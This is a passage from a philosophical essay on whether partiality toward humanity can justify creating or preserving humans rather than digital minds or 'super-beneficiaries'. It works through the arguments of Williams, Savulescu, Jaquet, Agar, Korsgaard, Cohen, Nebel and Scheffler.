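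They think the argument can at most set limits on enhancement. The interests of persons come first, so if improving people's moral characters were the only way to stop a small group from destroying humanity, partiality couldn't rule it out. Some enhancements also preserve what we value. Ageing takes away memory, movement and the senses, and people who extend their lives to keep these things are hardly rejecting their humanity. A longer-lived human keeps much of what our shared history has produced, while an artificial successor might keep very little. An argument too weak to forbid enhancement could therefore still count against replacement, though the interests of persons would still come first.

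The appeal to shared history also has problems. No living human helped to develop language, so what we share is an inheritance. A digital mind brought up on human languages and stories would receive a good part of it. Ethnic groups also have shared histories, so if history can justify partiality toward humanity, it can presumably justify some ethnic loyalties, including those of dominant groups. Williams notices that many people approve of such loyalties, up to a point, in subordinate groups but oppose them in dominant ones. Humans are the dominant group on Earth, though they might not be if super-beneficiaries arrived. Pugh and colleagues call their account a sketch and acknowledge that Cottingham and Scheffler doubt that this approach can justify partiality toward humanity.

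### Species and persons

Savulescu's main objection to Williams is that species is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is merely having certain chromosomes or being able to breed with certain other animals, and such facts have no moral significance. He thinks that being a person matters instead. He changes the burning building example so that the humans inside are permanently unconscious, and finds that the urge to send all possible help largely disappears. He also notes that we let doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state, which he thinks we would not do if we valued human life as such.

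Grau replies that other practices point the opposite way. He cites Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A human corpse is no more rational or sentient than a dead cow, so mental capacities can't explain why we treat them differently. McMahan concedes that it is hard to justify our eating and funerary practices in terms he would accept, but asks whether this is a problem for his theory or for the practices. Even if Diamond's example shows that humanity matters to us apart from personhood, it doesn't show that humanity matters in every context. Someone can refuse to eat a human body and still think that an artificial person has an equal claim to the last dose of a medicine.

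Grau also thinks Savulescu has the wrong concept of a human being in mind. People distinguished humans from other creatures long before anyone knew about chromosomes, and the ordinary concept includes much that biology leaves out. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. He expects we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human beings, in the sense we care about.

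This is a good reply to Savulescu, but it makes species loyalty harder to use as an argument against replacement. If the ordinary concept covers silicon neighbours, it may also cover emulated people, and perhaps other digital minds who live among us and share our ways. A defender of biological humanity would have to insist on the biological concept, and would then face the charge of arbitrariness again.

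Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) defends the view that humans have a special claim on our concern, and rights against us, that animals do not have. Part of the view's appeal is that it respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, which is difficult to do on theories based on personhood. Savulescu, who thinks moral status comes in degrees, accepts that on his theory smarter people have more of a right to live.

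But being human could be enough for full rights without being the only way to have them. Someone could accept everything Setiya says about humans and animals and still grant the same rights to an artificial person. Grau explicitly allows that a non-human animal might in some circumstances have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. So the best reason for rejecting personhood as the sole standard is that it excludes some humans, and that is no reason to exclude digital minds.

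### Where the conviction comes from

Another line of attack concerns the origins of our attitudes. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, imagines Pam, who comes home from a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. Then she remembers that she has eaten mushrooms of a kind that makes people hallucinate marsupials. There may still be a kangaroo, but she no longer has a good reason to think so. Jaquet believes that we are in Pam's position when it strikes us that humans matter more than other animals:

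1. This belief comes largely from tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group.
2. Tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs.
3. So, to the extent that it comes from tribalism, the belief is unjustified.

For the first premise, he cites evidence that people think of animals as an outgroup. In one experiment, British participants who matched names with words such as "pet" and "citizen" linked French names with animal words more often than they did English names. For the second premise, he argues that tribalism evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not it led them to moral truths. He adds that tribalism also produces racist beliefs, which are false.

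Jaquet has since drawn on another experiment to answer Kagan, who doubts that most people are speciesists. Kagan observes that hardly anyone watching Superman in agony thinks his suffering matters less because he isn't human, but that may only show that people like Superman. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which involved 559 Americans. Some read about the Atlans, an alien species who typically have minds as advanced as ours. Others read that Atlans typically have only basic minds, and a third group read about monkeys. The participants then considered four dilemmas in which they could help either a human or a non-human. Each individual's mind could be basic or advanced, regardless of what was typical of their species.

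| Non-human in the dilemmas | Favoured the human | Would flip a coin | Favoured the non-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlan, species typically advanced | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Atlan, species typically basic | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

If people cared only about personhood, they should have flipped a coin between a human and an Atlan with equally advanced minds. On a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the Atlan), with 4 for a coin flip, the average answer in the typically advanced group was 3.09, which supports Jaquet. But when the human had a basic mind and the Atlan an advanced one, the average was 4.03, though individual answers varied widely. On average, being human counted for about as much as having an advanced mind rather than a basic one. And only 55% favoured the human over typically advanced Atlans, which is not statistically distinguishable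 from half.

The monkey case is a problem for Jaquet. He describes the monkeys as newly discovered apes with abilities like ours, but Caviola and colleagues describe them as monkeys, which typically have basic minds. Participants were also much more willing to prioritize humans over monkeys than over Atlans who typically have basic minds, which surprised Caviola and colleagues. If tribalism makes us kinder to animals that resemble us, monkeys should have fared better than Atlans, who come from another planet. Perhaps the participants pictured the Atlans as looking human.

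In another of their studies, a single rescuer could bring food either to trapped humans or to trapped chimpanzees of similar mental ability. The rescuer was a human in half the scenarios and a chimpanzee in the other half. Many people thought that rescuers of either species should put their own kind first, whereas Nozick claims only that they may. Some people also tended to see humans as more valuable whatever the rescuer's species. The popular preference for humans therefore seems to be only partly agent-relative.

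Jaquet's debunking argument targets the agent-neutral belief that humans matter more than animals. Tribalism presumably also produces the agent-relative belief in partiality toward fellow humans, but it is less clearly a bad source for that belief. Jaquet considers the objection that loyalty to family is acceptable even though it comes from tribalism. He replies that it comes from other mechanisms, which evolved for small groups, and that our beliefs about family may be unjustified too. This reply doesn't cover loyalty to larger groups. Anyone who thinks that compatriots or members of a persecuted minority may sometimes favour one another already accepts that tribalism produces some correct beliefs. They need a way to tell these from the mistaken ones, and only something like Pugh and colleagues' test of valuable attachments could provide it.

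Williams can also reply that he doesn't treat our feelings about humanity as evidence of a moral fact independent of us. If there is no such fact, our feelings can't fail to match it. But he can't altogether ignore where those feelings come from, because he criticises racists for believing what it suited them to believe, and it suits humans to believe that humans come first.

### Humans who do not exist yet

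Everyone in the burning buildings already exists, as do the patients and castaways in the experiments. Partiality in these cases concerns whose interests to put first, which is a separate question from whom to create. For example, a patriot might feed her compatriots first in a famine without thinking that her country should have more people.

Partiality can still extend to some future humans. Suppose that a human town and a digital settlement will both exist in the year 3000, whatever we do, and we have to bury poisonous waste near one of them. If shared humanity is a reason to favour living humans, it seems an equally good reason to spare the town, even though its people won't be close relatives of anyone alive today. But Pugh and colleagues' account gives no obvious reason to create the human settlers on the empty moon, because nobody shares a history with people who never exist.

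Williams might do better here, because he speaks of loyalty to one's species, and one can be loyal to a group as well as to the people in it. Suppose his aliens instead promise that everyone now alive can live out a long and comfortable life with their prejudices intact, and ask only that nobody have any more children, so that happier beings can have the planet afterwards. Some people would refuse because they want children. But those who want none and still say "Defend humanity" want the group to continue, rather than to protect any particular human, as a member might want her choir to continue after she has left it.

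Humanity, however, is not much like a choir, which has a purpose and members who joined it and agreed to help keep it going. It may be closer to a people with its own language. Nobody chooses to be born into such a people, yet its last members may feel they owe it to their ancestors to pass the language on, though they could do so by teaching it to a digital mind.

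## Goods that count only within a form of life

Someone might want a language to survive because she thinks it contains poems nobody could write in any other, not out of loyalty to ancestors. Similarly, people might care about the future of humanity because of goods found only in human life. Nicholas Agar's case against creating posthumans starts from such goods. According to his species-relativism, members of one species may be right to value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another.

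### Agar's argument

Agar's target in *Humanity's End* (2010) is radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything now possible. As Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, explains, Agar has in mind intellects far greater than Einstein's and lives far longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. John Danaher reconstructs the argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). Slightly reworded, it goes:

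1. Humans should pursue policies that promote or honour their values, and avoid policies that might not.
2. Members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue it.

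Danaher supplied the first premise himself. The word "might" reflects Agar's appeal to the precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a very bad outcome can rule out a policy. Danaher warns that this principle is only a template until someone specifies what counts as damage, how strong the evidence must be and what we should do about it. The principle can also count against caution, because if a digital moon might be far better than a human one, choosing humans risks a great loss.

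The third premise is easier to defend for digital minds than for enhanced humans, since digital minds are not members of *Homo sapiens*. But the conclusion doesn't follow from step 4. A bat's life contains many experiences that have no value for humans, yet human values don't require a world without bats. Creating other kinds of beings goes against our values only if we lose something by it.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar says more about what we would lose. He contrasts two ways of measuring how much an enhancement benefits the person who has it, which Danaher explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). A greater capacity never makes her worse off on the objective ideal, but it can on the anthropocentric ideal, which uses human standards. By those standards, an extra 100 IQ points might improve her life while an extra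 500 might spoil it.

The difference depends on what Alasdair MacIntyre called internal goods. Prize money is an external good of chess, while planning an attack is internal to the game. A player with a brain implant as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would win more prizes, but Agar thinks she would miss the experience Kasparov had of developing a talent over many years. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews answers that people too brilliant for our problems would presumably find harder ones. That is plausible, but it shows only that they would have goods of their own, which Agar can accept.

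### Three ways a good could be human

Ruth and Nell have been friends for sixty years and know that they don't have many left. Part of what they value in the friendship depends on knowing this. Other goods could be available only to digital minds, such as two of them merging for an afternoon and then separating, each remembering the other's life from the inside. In what sense might the friendship be a human good and merging a digital one?

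Perhaps the friendship has value only for humans. This could mean that it benefits only humans, as a carrot benefits a rabbit but not a cat. Korsgaard uses the carrot example against G. E. Moore in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025). Moore thought that something is good for you only if it is good in itself and you have it, or if your having it is a good state of affairs. Korsgaard replies that if friendship were good in itself, friends would be good for tortoises, which are solitary. Impartial theories can easily allow for this relativity. They count benefits equally whoever receives them, even if Ruth benefits from friendship and a digital mind benefits from merging.

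But "for humans" can also mean "from a human standpoint". On this reading, humans have reason to prefer a world with friendships like Ruth and Nell's, digital minds don't, and neither side is making a mistake. This does conflict with impartial value, because the value of an outcome would then depend on who is judging. Agar seems to hold a view of this kind. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies 2017) describes his example from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien "pod people" without emotions replace humans. Agar thinks that being a pod person isn't objectively bad, but that a human would still be making a mistake by becoming one.

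The friendship might instead be valuable from every standpoint but available only to humans. A digital mind could then be glad that such friendships exist, as a deaf person can be glad that there are concerts. Impartial theorists can accommodate this by counting more kinds of good, but they must then count merging as well. If the 1,000 humans on the moon formed 500 such friendships, each would have to be worth 1,500 units of welfare to make up for the digital moon's lead of 750,000. That is fifteen times the lifetime welfare of both friends together, and any value in merging would raise the figure. It is also doubtful that only humans could have the friendship, because it seems to require a limited life rather than human DNA, and a designer could limit two digital minds to sixty years together.

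Or humans may merely be the ones who appreciate the good, as perhaps with sport. In *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, Falao (2016) reports Agar's observation that we keep watching 1,500-metre runners, although any used car is faster, because we can imagine being in their place. Posthumans might find the race dull. In *Book review*, Bronstein (2010) similarly remarks that few humans much enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do. On an impartial theory, these are differences of taste. The spectators' pleasure counts, but where there are no spectators, nobody is worse off without the race. If the race has real value that digital minds overlook, that value still belongs in the impartial ranking.

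### Important to whom?

Korsgaard agrees that what benefits a creature depends on what kind of creature it is, but denies that this lets us disregard the good of other kinds. Like Williams, she rejects the cosmic point of view, but she does so to argue against human superiority. *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2022) summarises her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), in which she claims that everything important is important to someone and everything good is good for someone. She calls such value "tethered". If someone says that humans are more important than dogs, Korsgaard asks to whom. We may be more important to ourselves, but to be more important absolutely, we would have to matter more even from the dogs' point of view. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she finds this hard to believe unless the whole world exists for the sake of human good.

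Something can be good for Ruth and also worth promoting from everyone's point of view, so value need not all be relative. Korsgaard adapts an argument of Kant's to hold that when we act for our own good, we treat it as absolutely valuable, simply because we are creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Other animals are such creatures too, so we must treat their good the same way. A digital mind that was conscious and acted to keep itself going would seem to qualify as well. So Ruth couldn't dismiss merging as worthless just because it would do nothing for her.

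Korsgaard thinks a dog's life is no worse for lacking music and science, because they would not be good for a creature that can't appreciate them. By the same reasoning, human lives are no worse for lacking goods that only digital minds can enjoy, so digital minds would have no grounds to look down on a human like Ruth for never having merged with another mind.

Korsgaard also denies that we can add up what is good for different individuals. In her example, Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. If we give some of Adam's chocolate to Bella, who loves it more, he drops to 5 and she rises to 9. The total increases from 12 to 14, but on Korsgaard's view we can say only that the change is better for Bella and worse for Adam. A bouquet of red flowers is red because redness is a property of each flower. But she argues that goodness is a relation to someone, and there is no combined person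 for whom 14 is better than 12.

Bella is a super-beneficiary on a small scale. If Korsgaard is right, nobody enjoys the 100,000 units of welfare in Hong's world of super-beneficiaries, and the size of that total is no reason to bring it about. But her argument doesn't depend on differences between kinds, since Adam and Bella are both human. It also makes it hard to explain why saving five people is better than saving one. Korsgaard admits that her view may seem "wildly counterintuitive" here, and looks for reasons to benefit many people that don't involve adding up their welfare. One is the common good, by which she means what is good for each citizen taken separately. That would help the committee only if something were good for every human and every digital mind alike.

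### Without a common scale

The chocolate example depends on measuring Adam's and Bella's happiness in the same units. This may be impossible for beings of very different kinds. If a digital mind's good depends on its own nature, comparing its score of 80 with a human's 50 might be like comparing decibels with degrees. The claim that either kind of life is better would then be undefined.

Suppose one unit of human welfare is worth r units of digital welfare. On the total view, the human moon is better only if r is above 16, because the digital minds have sixteen times as many units. On the average view, r need only be above 1.6. If there is no fact about r, neither moon is better, and the committee has no more reason to choose the humans than the digital minds.

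But there may be some facts about r. Pain seems bad for any being that feels it, and Agar allows that species may share some values. An emulated human would have most of the goods that we have. Suppose such comparisons show only that r is between 1/10 and 10. The average view then gives no ranking, but the total view ranks the digital moon higher, because its total is greater at every value in that range. In Hong's case, where ten super-beneficiaries with 100 units each replace a human with 1 unit, a totalist could avoid calling the change an improvement only if r might be 1,000 or more. So incomparability blocks the argument for replacement only if it is very extensive, and it would have to be even more extensive each time engineers made digital minds more efficient.

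In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard suggests that some things may be both better and worse for animals with more unified selves, which may explain why we would save a person before a simpler animal. A digital mind with a far more unified self than ours might then have more at stake than we do, so her own suggestion also makes incomparability less useful to humans.

Korsgaard thinks that someone creating a world can be obliged to choose one world over another even when the two are incomparable. She compares a prosperous world with an overcrowded and violent one whose inhabitants are entirely different people. She agrees with strong person-affecting theorists that neither is better if we merely contemplate them. But she thinks anyone creating a world would owe it to "whoever gets created" to make that world as good as possible, and so should choose the prosperous one.

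If the scores are comparable, the committee may have to choose the digital moon, where whoever gets created has 80 rather than 50. But Korsgaard describes the duty as making the world as good as possible for whatever sentient beings one creates, which seems to leave open what kind of beings to create. That would fit her objection to re-engineering wild animals so that none are predators. She argues that extensively changing animals' natures doesn't benefit them, because it only puts other animals in their place, which she calls a form of gentrification.

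Korsgaard also objects to destroying a miserable world to make room for a happy one, because this would be better for nobody and worse for everyone who died sooner as a result. It is harder to find an objection in her work to a last human generation dying out comfortably. She thinks we have reason to preserve the communities on which individual animals depend, but not species as such.

### Would humans want posthuman goods?

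Before writing *Humanity's End*, Agar distinguished universal values, such as the moral status of persons, from local ones. A parent values her own child above cleverer children, and he thought humans could value humanity in the same way. This comparison doesn't really support a claim about special human goods, because parents are partial to their child without usually thinking that the child enjoys something other children cannot have.

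In his letter in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom, 2007), James Hughes is happy for people to cherish their humanity or even their mortality, as long as they don't stop others from seeking longer and healthier lives. Agar doubts that such choices can remain private, since posthumans might be disastrous for people who stayed as they were.

Bostrom argues that human values already give us reason to go beyond human life. We want to stay healthy, for example, and he estimates that without lethal diseases we would live for about a thousand years. Agar had objected that a posthuman's better mind gives us no more reason to adopt its values than a dog's better sense of smell gives us to adopt the dog's. Bostrom answers that he is appealing to our values, not to a posthuman's. This seems right about health, but it supports enhancing humans rather than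 replacing them. A person's wish to be healthy at 900 is not fulfilled when a digital stranger reaches that age in good health.

The philosopher Mark Walker raised another challenge. He asked Agar why, if losing our present interests is so bad, a ten-year-old shouldn't take a "Peter Pan pill" that stops children from developing beyond that age. As Falao reports, Agar replied that children learn early on that childhood is temporary, while adults do not see adulthood as a stage on the way to something else. But people who grew up expecting enhancement might see adulthood as such a stage. Blackford adds that adults already choose to become parents or doctors knowing that their values will change. He thinks radical enhancement differs mainly because nobody has yet been through it to tell us what it is like.

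Falao also accuses Agar of circular reasoning for assuming that human experiences are the ones worth preserving. He imagines giving a cat human intelligence and speech. It would lose many of the pleasures of being a cat, but might gain closer bonds with people and an interest in philosophy. The charge of circularity seems too strong, because we have to judge a change by some values, and Blackford finds it plausible that we can use only those we have now. Blackford objects instead that human values need not include remaining human. Many people resent ageing and would gladly be rid of it. Agar therefore has to show that, by our own standards, we would lose more than we gained, and his first two premises don't establish this.

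It is also unclear who counts as human. Agar uses the biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. Blackford doubts this and suggests that ageless people might marry among themselves, as the rich do in Hollywood, without becoming a separate species. Bronstein would define a species as a group engaged in "a common act of social reproduction", which could include a digital mind that helped bring up our children.

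Davies thinks Agar's argument doesn't need to appeal to species. A young radical may dread growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalists are human. Davies argues that a value's importance to the person who holds it is what matters. If he is right, people who don't care about distinctively human goods don't have this reason to protect them.

Posthumans would presumably value their own lives as much as we value ours. Agar can accept this, since he accepts that pod people are content. But species-relativism then has the same limitation as Nozick's principle about loyalty to one's species, which is that digital minds can use it too. Agar's defence works only while posthumans don't exist. He calls the wish to prevent their existence "existential prejudice" and thinks it differs from racism because nobody in the group exists to suffer from it. He agrees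 that once posthumans exist, we cannot deny their moral status.

### A reason to create more humans?

In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar asks whether enhancement would be good for the person who undergoes it. In *Humanity's End*, he mainly worries that people would lose interest in what they now care about, grow apart from their children and no longer identify with athletes. These would be losses for people who already have the goods in question. Ruth has a reason to refuse an operation that would make Nell seem boring, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to create more people like Ruth. Similarly, if carrots are good for rabbits, that is a reason to feed them carrots, but not to breed more rabbits.

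One could instead say that friendships like Ruth and Nell's make any world better. That would be a reason to create humans, but merging might equally be a reason to create digital minds, and the committee would have to weigh the two. If the friendship has value only from a human standpoint, humans could leave merging out of the comparison. They would still need to explain why they should create more of what they value as well as protect what exists, since Ruth can treasure her friendship without wanting the universe to contain as many like it as possible.

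Parental love offers a more direct reason, because nobody can have it without a child. Agar thinks many parents would be terrified of having a child who saw them as permanently stuck at the "da-da" stage. People who want a child whose life they can share therefore have a reason to have a human one. Their children may have the same reason, so humanity could continue indefinitely without anyone caring about the species as such.

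This reason does not apply to people who don't want children, and it wouldn't exclude a digital child who grew up at an ordinary pace and shared its parents' jokes. It also doesn't require humanity to stay as it is. According to Falao, Agar doesn't object to changes spread over many generations, even if they eventually produce beings too different from us to count as human, because each generation could still relate to its own children.

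## The preference for keeping what already exists

Agar has to show that human life contains goods that posthumans would lack or fail to value. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen did not have to show this. He thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing because it already exists, even if we could replace it with something better, and he applied this to human beings.

### A statue, a college and the human race

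Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". He complains that someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly finer one treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*).

Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. Someone can value it as the particular valuable thing it is (particular valuing) or because of its special relation to her (personal valuing). In one of his examples, a college teaches only undergraduates, and some new professors want to admit doctoral students too, which would improve the undergraduates' education. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, quote the reply Cohen has a long-serving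 professor make. The professor says that he and his colleagues may want to preserve what they are, which is personal valuing. He then appeals to particular valuing, adding that the college is "a valuable social creation", which gives even outsiders a reason to leave it alone.

Cohen treats humanity in much the same way. He asks whether we should use genetic engineering to eliminate envy, and says he would not want to lose all our bad features, partly because they are "part of the package" that makes us the creatures we cherish. He thinks we have one reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain kind of value, and another because "they are us". He also thinks we should accept some things as given. He finds it "ghastly" to imagine a man steadily replacing the defective parts of his body, including his brain, with perfect artificial ones.

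Chappell's token-pluralist also values each person separately, but she still chooses the outcome with more welfare and merely regrets what she gives up. Cohen thinks the fact that something already exists should affect the choice itself. It isn't clear that he has justified this further step. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, describes Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who likes making particular paintings but has no interest in maximising the world's stock of art and doesn't much care about preserving art. If Jill's attitude makes sense, one can value particular things rather than value in general without favouring those that already exist.

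Nebel tries to supply the missing reason. Some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and it is usually good for such a thing to go on existing. But it can't be better for a thing to come into existence than never to exist. So we have a reason to preserve such things that doesn't apply to creating new ones.

### Protection for whoever is here

Digital minds can value things personally, just as they can have the loyalty that Williams defended. Particular valuing doesn't depend on who the valuer is. If humans are valuable, a digital mind has a reason to preserve them, just as outsiders have a reason to preserve the college. Humans have the same kind of reason to preserve any valuable digital mind that already exists, even if its replacement would be happier.

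Suppose a city has had 1,000 human and 1,000 digital residents for two centuries, each with a welfare of 50. The power that runs the digital residents could instead run 1,000 newer digital minds or support 1,000 more humans, in either case with a welfare of 60 each. Either replacement would raise total welfare by 10,000. A conservative in Cohen's sense has reason to refuse both, whereas someone partial to humans might welcome the second.

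A constraint against killing would also protect the digital residents, but Cohen's bias covers more than lives. If all the humans chose to emigrate, nobody would die, but a way of life the two groups had built together would end. A conservative could regret this even if every human were better off elsewhere.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, suggest that Cohen's examples are persuasive largely because the things in them have a history. They imagine that Michelangelo could make an even better statue, an Eve, by destroying his David. That seems wrong. But if he had only just finished the Eve and had an idea for something better still, destroying the Eve would seem much less bad. This is plausible for statues, but less so for persons. A newborn baby has hardly any history, and nobody thinks its parents may exchange it for a happier one. Similarly,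 a digital mind switched on this morning may have as strong a claim to be preserved as one that has lived in the city for two centuries.

Now suppose there are eight billion humans and no digital minds yet. A conservative has reason to oppose killing the humans to make room for super-beneficiaries. Shiller's plan is harder for a conservative to oppose, because everyone now alive would live out a natural life. Pugh and colleagues point out that future humans can't have particular value because they don't exist yet. Nebel's version gives us no reason to create them either, because existing wouldn't be better for them than not existing.

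A conservative can reply that humanity itself exists now. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, takes Cohen's principle to cover practices, cultures and institutions as well as persons and works of art. A college that elected no new fellows would disappear in sixty years or so, even if it expelled nobody. If humanity is like the college, the wish to preserve it gives people an indirect reason to have children. As Pugh and colleagues note, Robert Adams suggested in 1979 that we may prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species.

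This indirect reason doesn't require any particular number of humans. A few million might be enough, which is closer to Shiller's small human communities than his critics would like. It also gives the committee little reason to settle humans on the moon, and a strict conservative might prefer to leave the moon as it is.

Cohen's bias also favours the replacement once a replacement is complete. Suppose digital minds drove the humans out of the city last year and moved into their homes. The newcomers now exist, so the bias protects them and does nothing for the exiles. Nebel thinks conservatives should want some lost things back. If All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, had just become a Christian rock label, Cohen would surely have wanted to undo the change. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view favoured new things over the things they had replaced, but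 saw this as a shortcoming. The exiles would have to appeal to justice, which Cohen thought always overrides the bias.

### Who could carry on the singing

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, applies a similar conservatism to the future. He starts from what people value rather than from whatever has value. Part of valuing a practice is wanting it to last, and a practice can't outlast its present participants unless others take it up. So people who value music or science have reason to want there to be later generations who will sing and do research.

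In a review of the book, Greaves sets out four kinds of reason Scheffler gives. Many of us love humanity. We also value things that would disappear with it, such as graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. We have an interest in people existing after us, because much of what we do would otherwise lose value, as a philosopher's work would if she were only filling a private diary. Finally, the value of our lives depends on future people, and their prospects depend on us, so Scheffler thinks there is something like reciprocity between us and them.

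Digital successors could satisfy many of these reasons. They could read the philosopher's books and laugh at the jokes, but a surgeon's career-long work on improving hip replacements would be useful only to successors with hips. Scheffler says that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". Crocker (2021) argues that we would and should care about our successors for Scheffler's reasons even if they were connected to us in very unfamiliar ways.

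In a paper on Scheffler's book, Wallace argues that we love humanity not just as a biological species, but as one that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. That might seem to favour digital minds who kept our culture alive over humans who had forgotten it. But Wallace also observes that our biological limits shape nearly all meaningful human activities, and that these activities might seem to lose their value if those limits changed too much.

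Suppose a village choir replaces each singer who retires with a digital mind in a robot body. After fifty years no human singers are left, but the choir still sings the old carols on Christmas Eve and still argues about the tempo. A founding member might well feel that her choir had survived. She would be less likely to feel this if the new singers never ran out of breath, learned every piece instantly and came to rehearsals only out of politeness. If so, attachment to a practice is better evidence about what our successors should be like than about whether they should be human.

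Love may give someone reason to regret a loss even when what they lost is replaced. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel says Job still had reason to regret losing his first children. Someone who loves humanity itself might likewise regret its loss, even if an excellent substitute took its place.

Greaves doubts that Scheffler has offered an alternative to the utilitarian account. He may only be describing what we care about, in which case we can still ask why we should want beautiful singing to continue after we are gone. Or he may mean that future generations matter to us because we recognise that they matter, which utilitarians already believe. If he means the latter, a flourishing digital generation would presumably matter too, and human successors would have no special claim.

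Scheffler's conservatism also protects less than Cohen's. As Nebel explains, Scheffler thinks we can value only what we are acquainted with, and that we needn't care about every valuable thing. Nebel objects that he has some reason to preserve opera, Slavic literature and other people's children, although he doesn't value them. In the mixed city, a human who had never come to value her digital neighbours would have no conservative reason, on Scheffler's view, to preserve them, though she might have other reasons, such as not wanting to harm them.

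### How much the preference weighs

Cohen allows that a large enough improvement can justify a replacement, though we should still lament the loss. In his statue example, the replacement is "merely somewhat better". To keep a human rather than ten of Hong's super-beneficiaries, a conservative would have to count existing welfare about 1,000 times as heavily as new welfare. Few people would save one statue if that meant going without a thousand equally good ones.

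Justice limits the bias further. Cohen thought that justice requires us to correct for bad luck, and Pugh and colleagues argue that this commits him to supporting some genetic enhancement for people born with less talent. Similarly, if the humans in the mixed city had unjustly kept most of the power supply for themselves, they would have to share it, even if they lost some of their traditions as a result.

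Pugh and colleagues also deny that Cohen's conservatism supports a sweeping objection to enhancement. Cohen wanted All Souls College to keep its character, but he didn't object to every change. Installing plumbing and electricity preserved that character, whereas a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be an intrusion. Some enhancements even conserve what people value, as when a pathologically envious husband saves his marriage by taking a drug for his envy. On this account, replacing humanity all at once with digital strangers looks like demolishing the college. Gradual changes that respected what already existed would be harder to condemn, even if the eventual result were just as different from humanity today.

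Davies, who compares Agar's view with Cohen's, is less comfortable with slow change. He imagines a young couple in love who go into politics and drift apart, until they stay married mainly to impress the voters. By then neither regrets it, but Davies thinks that if they had foreseen it at the start, they would have had strong reason to resist. Humanity could be in the same position if each generation became slightly less human and none of them minded.

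Davies thinks Agar has found a real but limited reason against radically increasing human intelligence. A woman whose intellect far outgrew her partner's might lose interest in much of what they shared, though they could still enjoy food, travel and sex together. Other reasons can outweigh this one, and because Agar objects only to radical enhancement, his worry applies when the benefits are likely to be greatest. Davies is less persuaded by Agar's worry that if ageing ended, people with centuries to lose would be afraid to drive to the cinema. People don't weigh small risks so carefully now, and Davies sees no reason to think they would start.

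### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that people who resist improvements are often just biased toward the status quo. Nebel explains their reversal test, in which people who oppose a change in one direction consider a change in the other. Opponents of making humans more intelligent seldom want to make them less intelligent, so they seem to think our present level is about right. Bostrom and Ord find it unlikely that we happen to be at the best level, and ask for an explanation. The burdens or risks of change might provide one. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect an irrational bias. Pugh and colleagues raise the same worry about Cohen's conservatism.

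Nebel replies that if Cohen is right, a conservative can pass the test without claiming that the present level is best. A change in either direction might damage something valuable, such as an existing way of life, which is a reason to oppose both. A resident of the mixed city might oppose making it either 70% human or 70% digital because she believes either change would break up a community worth preserving, even if she doesn't think an even split is ideal. If the city had been 70% human for two centuries, she could reasonably have wanted to keep it that way. Nebel argues that such preferences can be consistent because they depend on different starting points.

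Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for change may still be stronger. It also depends on Cohen's principle, which Nebel doesn't try to prove in his 2015 paper and criticises in his later one. The principle implies, for example, that we have reason to keep a pleasant sensation when we could have a more pleasant one instead, which seems wrong. The reply also doesn't help when a change would destroy nothing. If the city could build a new district on waste ground without disturbing anyone, a resident who wanted it to be for humans rather than digital minds would need a different argument.

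## Value theories that make room for one's own kind

The resident might say that the human district would be the better outcome. She would then be proposing a different theory of value, rather than asking for permission to depart from the impartial one. On some theories of this kind, an outcome can be better relative to humans and worse relative to digital minds. On others, human welfare counts for more than an equal amount of digital minds' welfare, no matter who is judging.

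### Better relative to whom?

Philosophers proposed agent-relative value mainly to explain why some acts are wrong even when they prevent more acts of the same kind. Schroeder's *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007) gives the example of Franz, who can stop Hans and Jens from committing a murder each only by committing one himself. Most people think he mustn't. A consequentialist can't explain this by saying that Franz's murder would be worse than the other two together, because Hans is under the same constraint. His murder would then also have to be worse than Franz's and Jens's together, and the two claims can't both be true.

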